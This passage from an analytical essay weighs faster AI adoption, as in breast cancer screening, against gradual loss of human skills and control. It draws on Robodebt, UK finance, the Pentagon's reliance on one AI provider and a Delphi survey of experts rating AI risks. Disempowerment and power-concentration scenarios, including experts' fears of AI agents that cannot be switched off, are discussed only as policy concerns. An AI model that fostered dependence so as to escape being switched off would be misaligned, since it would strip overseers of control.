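Others consider delay the greater harm. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, claimed that slowing AI down will lead to deaths. That claim is hard to test for AI in general, but it can be quite strong for a particular service. If a breast screening programme finds 500 cancers a year, the 29 per cent increase in the Swedish trial would mean about 145 more. Some of those would never have caused harm, but every year without the software would delay detection of the others.

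The argument supports adopting the software, but it doesn't require the programme to dismiss the radiologists whose time it saves. A programme could use the software to detect more cancers and give up part of the financial savings to keep radiologists as a fallback. This conflicts with *Gradual Disempowerment* only where the money or staff needed to preserve human capacity would otherwise go to patient care. A country short of breast radiologists faces that choice, and it would probably be wrong to let cancers go undetected today to guard against a dependence it might regret in twenty years.

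### Where the views part

One disagreement is about how quickly institutions will adopt AI. Evidence from UK finance so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption will be slow, since 86 per cent of surveyed firms use AI but hardly any have given agents broad autonomy. Evidence from hospitals gives them less support. *AI as Normal Technology* cites Epic's first sepsis model to show how hard it is to make AI work in medicine, yet hundreds of hospitals adopted the model and some came to depend on it. Slow adoption also gives only limited protection against lost skills, because an office that never replaces retiring staff can lose all their skills over twenty years without anyone deciding that it should.

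The views also differ on whether competition puts institutions that keep human capacity at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to lose to companies without it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that customers and regulators punish carelessness too, and they point to self-driving cars, where the more cautious developer outlasted rivals that had serious accidents. The evidence from the sectors is mixed. McClatchy's newspapers cut reporters and turned to AI because they were losing money. Public offices have no competitors, but a savings target can create much the same pressure, as it did in Robodebt.

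A rule can remove the disadvantage within one country. If keeping trained staff costs £5 million a year, a bank that is alone in doing so is £5 million a year worse off than its rivals, but if the regulator requires it of every bank of that size, none of them is at a disadvantage to the others. The rule doesn't help against foreign banks that are free to ignore it. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes this point about whole countries, and warns that the most powerful economies could end up being those where people have the least influence.

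The last question is whether voters and courts still work as checks. They did in Australia and the Netherlands, but slowly. The Australian government stopped relying on averaged income about three years after Robodebt's national rollout, and the Dutch government resigned more than a decade after the first false accusations. Both governments still needed their citizens' votes, taxes and labour, so neither case shows what would happen if a government no longer needed them. Robodebt's error was also easier to prove than an error in a complicated model would be.

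Until this year, the Pentagon had only one company's models on its classified systems. This is the kind of concentration that Davidson and colleagues warn about, and it is the closest the sector evidence comes to the coup scenario, though none of that evidence tests the scenario directly.

### How experts rated the risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists to rate 24 dangers from AI over the five years to 2030. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran for three rounds in late 2025.

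Two of the 24 risks are close to this subject. "Overreliance and unsafe use" covers trusting or depending on AI too much, including in emergencies. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" covers handing key decisions to AI until people lose control over their lives or become mentally weaker.

Overreliance came eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, but only 20th by expected severity. The median rating for healthcare's vulnerability to it was 4 out of 5. Loss of agency was not in the top five on either list. Power centralisation, which is closer to what Davidson and colleagues fear, ranked second among the experts' concerns and fourth by severity. The experts gave it an 18 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, or 11 per cent if governments and companies take pragmatic precautions. Even with such precautions, they gave each of the 24 risks, including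 overreliance and loss of agency, at least a 5 per cent chance of causing one.

Those estimates are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. "Catastrophic" also covered outcomes as different as a million deaths and a financial loss of $100 billion, which a large economy could recover from.

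The gap between eighth and 20th place for overreliance is more informative. Part of the reason may be that everybody answered the question about concerns, while only experts in a given risk rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that the experts were worried about things the severity scale didn't capture. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, such as deaths, financial loss and damage to democracy, but had no category for lost skills. Its grades for environmental damage depended partly on whether the damage could be reversed, and it classed "authoritarian lock-in" as a catastrophe for democracy, but it otherwise included little about how hard a harm would be to undo.

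Some experts themselves raised the possibility that dependence could become irreversible. One wrote that overreliance grows unnoticed and becomes "extremely difficult to reverse once institutionalized". Another feared that people would come to depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that they could no longer turn them off to find out what had gone wrong. A third doubted that better products would help, because companies that deploy AI often have reasons to ignore even effective safeguards against overreliance.

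The five-year horizon also gives more weight to sudden harms than to gradual ones. If a tenth of an office's experienced caseworkers leave each year and nobody replaces them, 59 per cent will remain after five years, and the office could rebuild its workforce fairly quickly. After twenty years, only 12 per cent will remain. An expert who foresaw this decline could still have rated the severity of overreliance as low for 2030.
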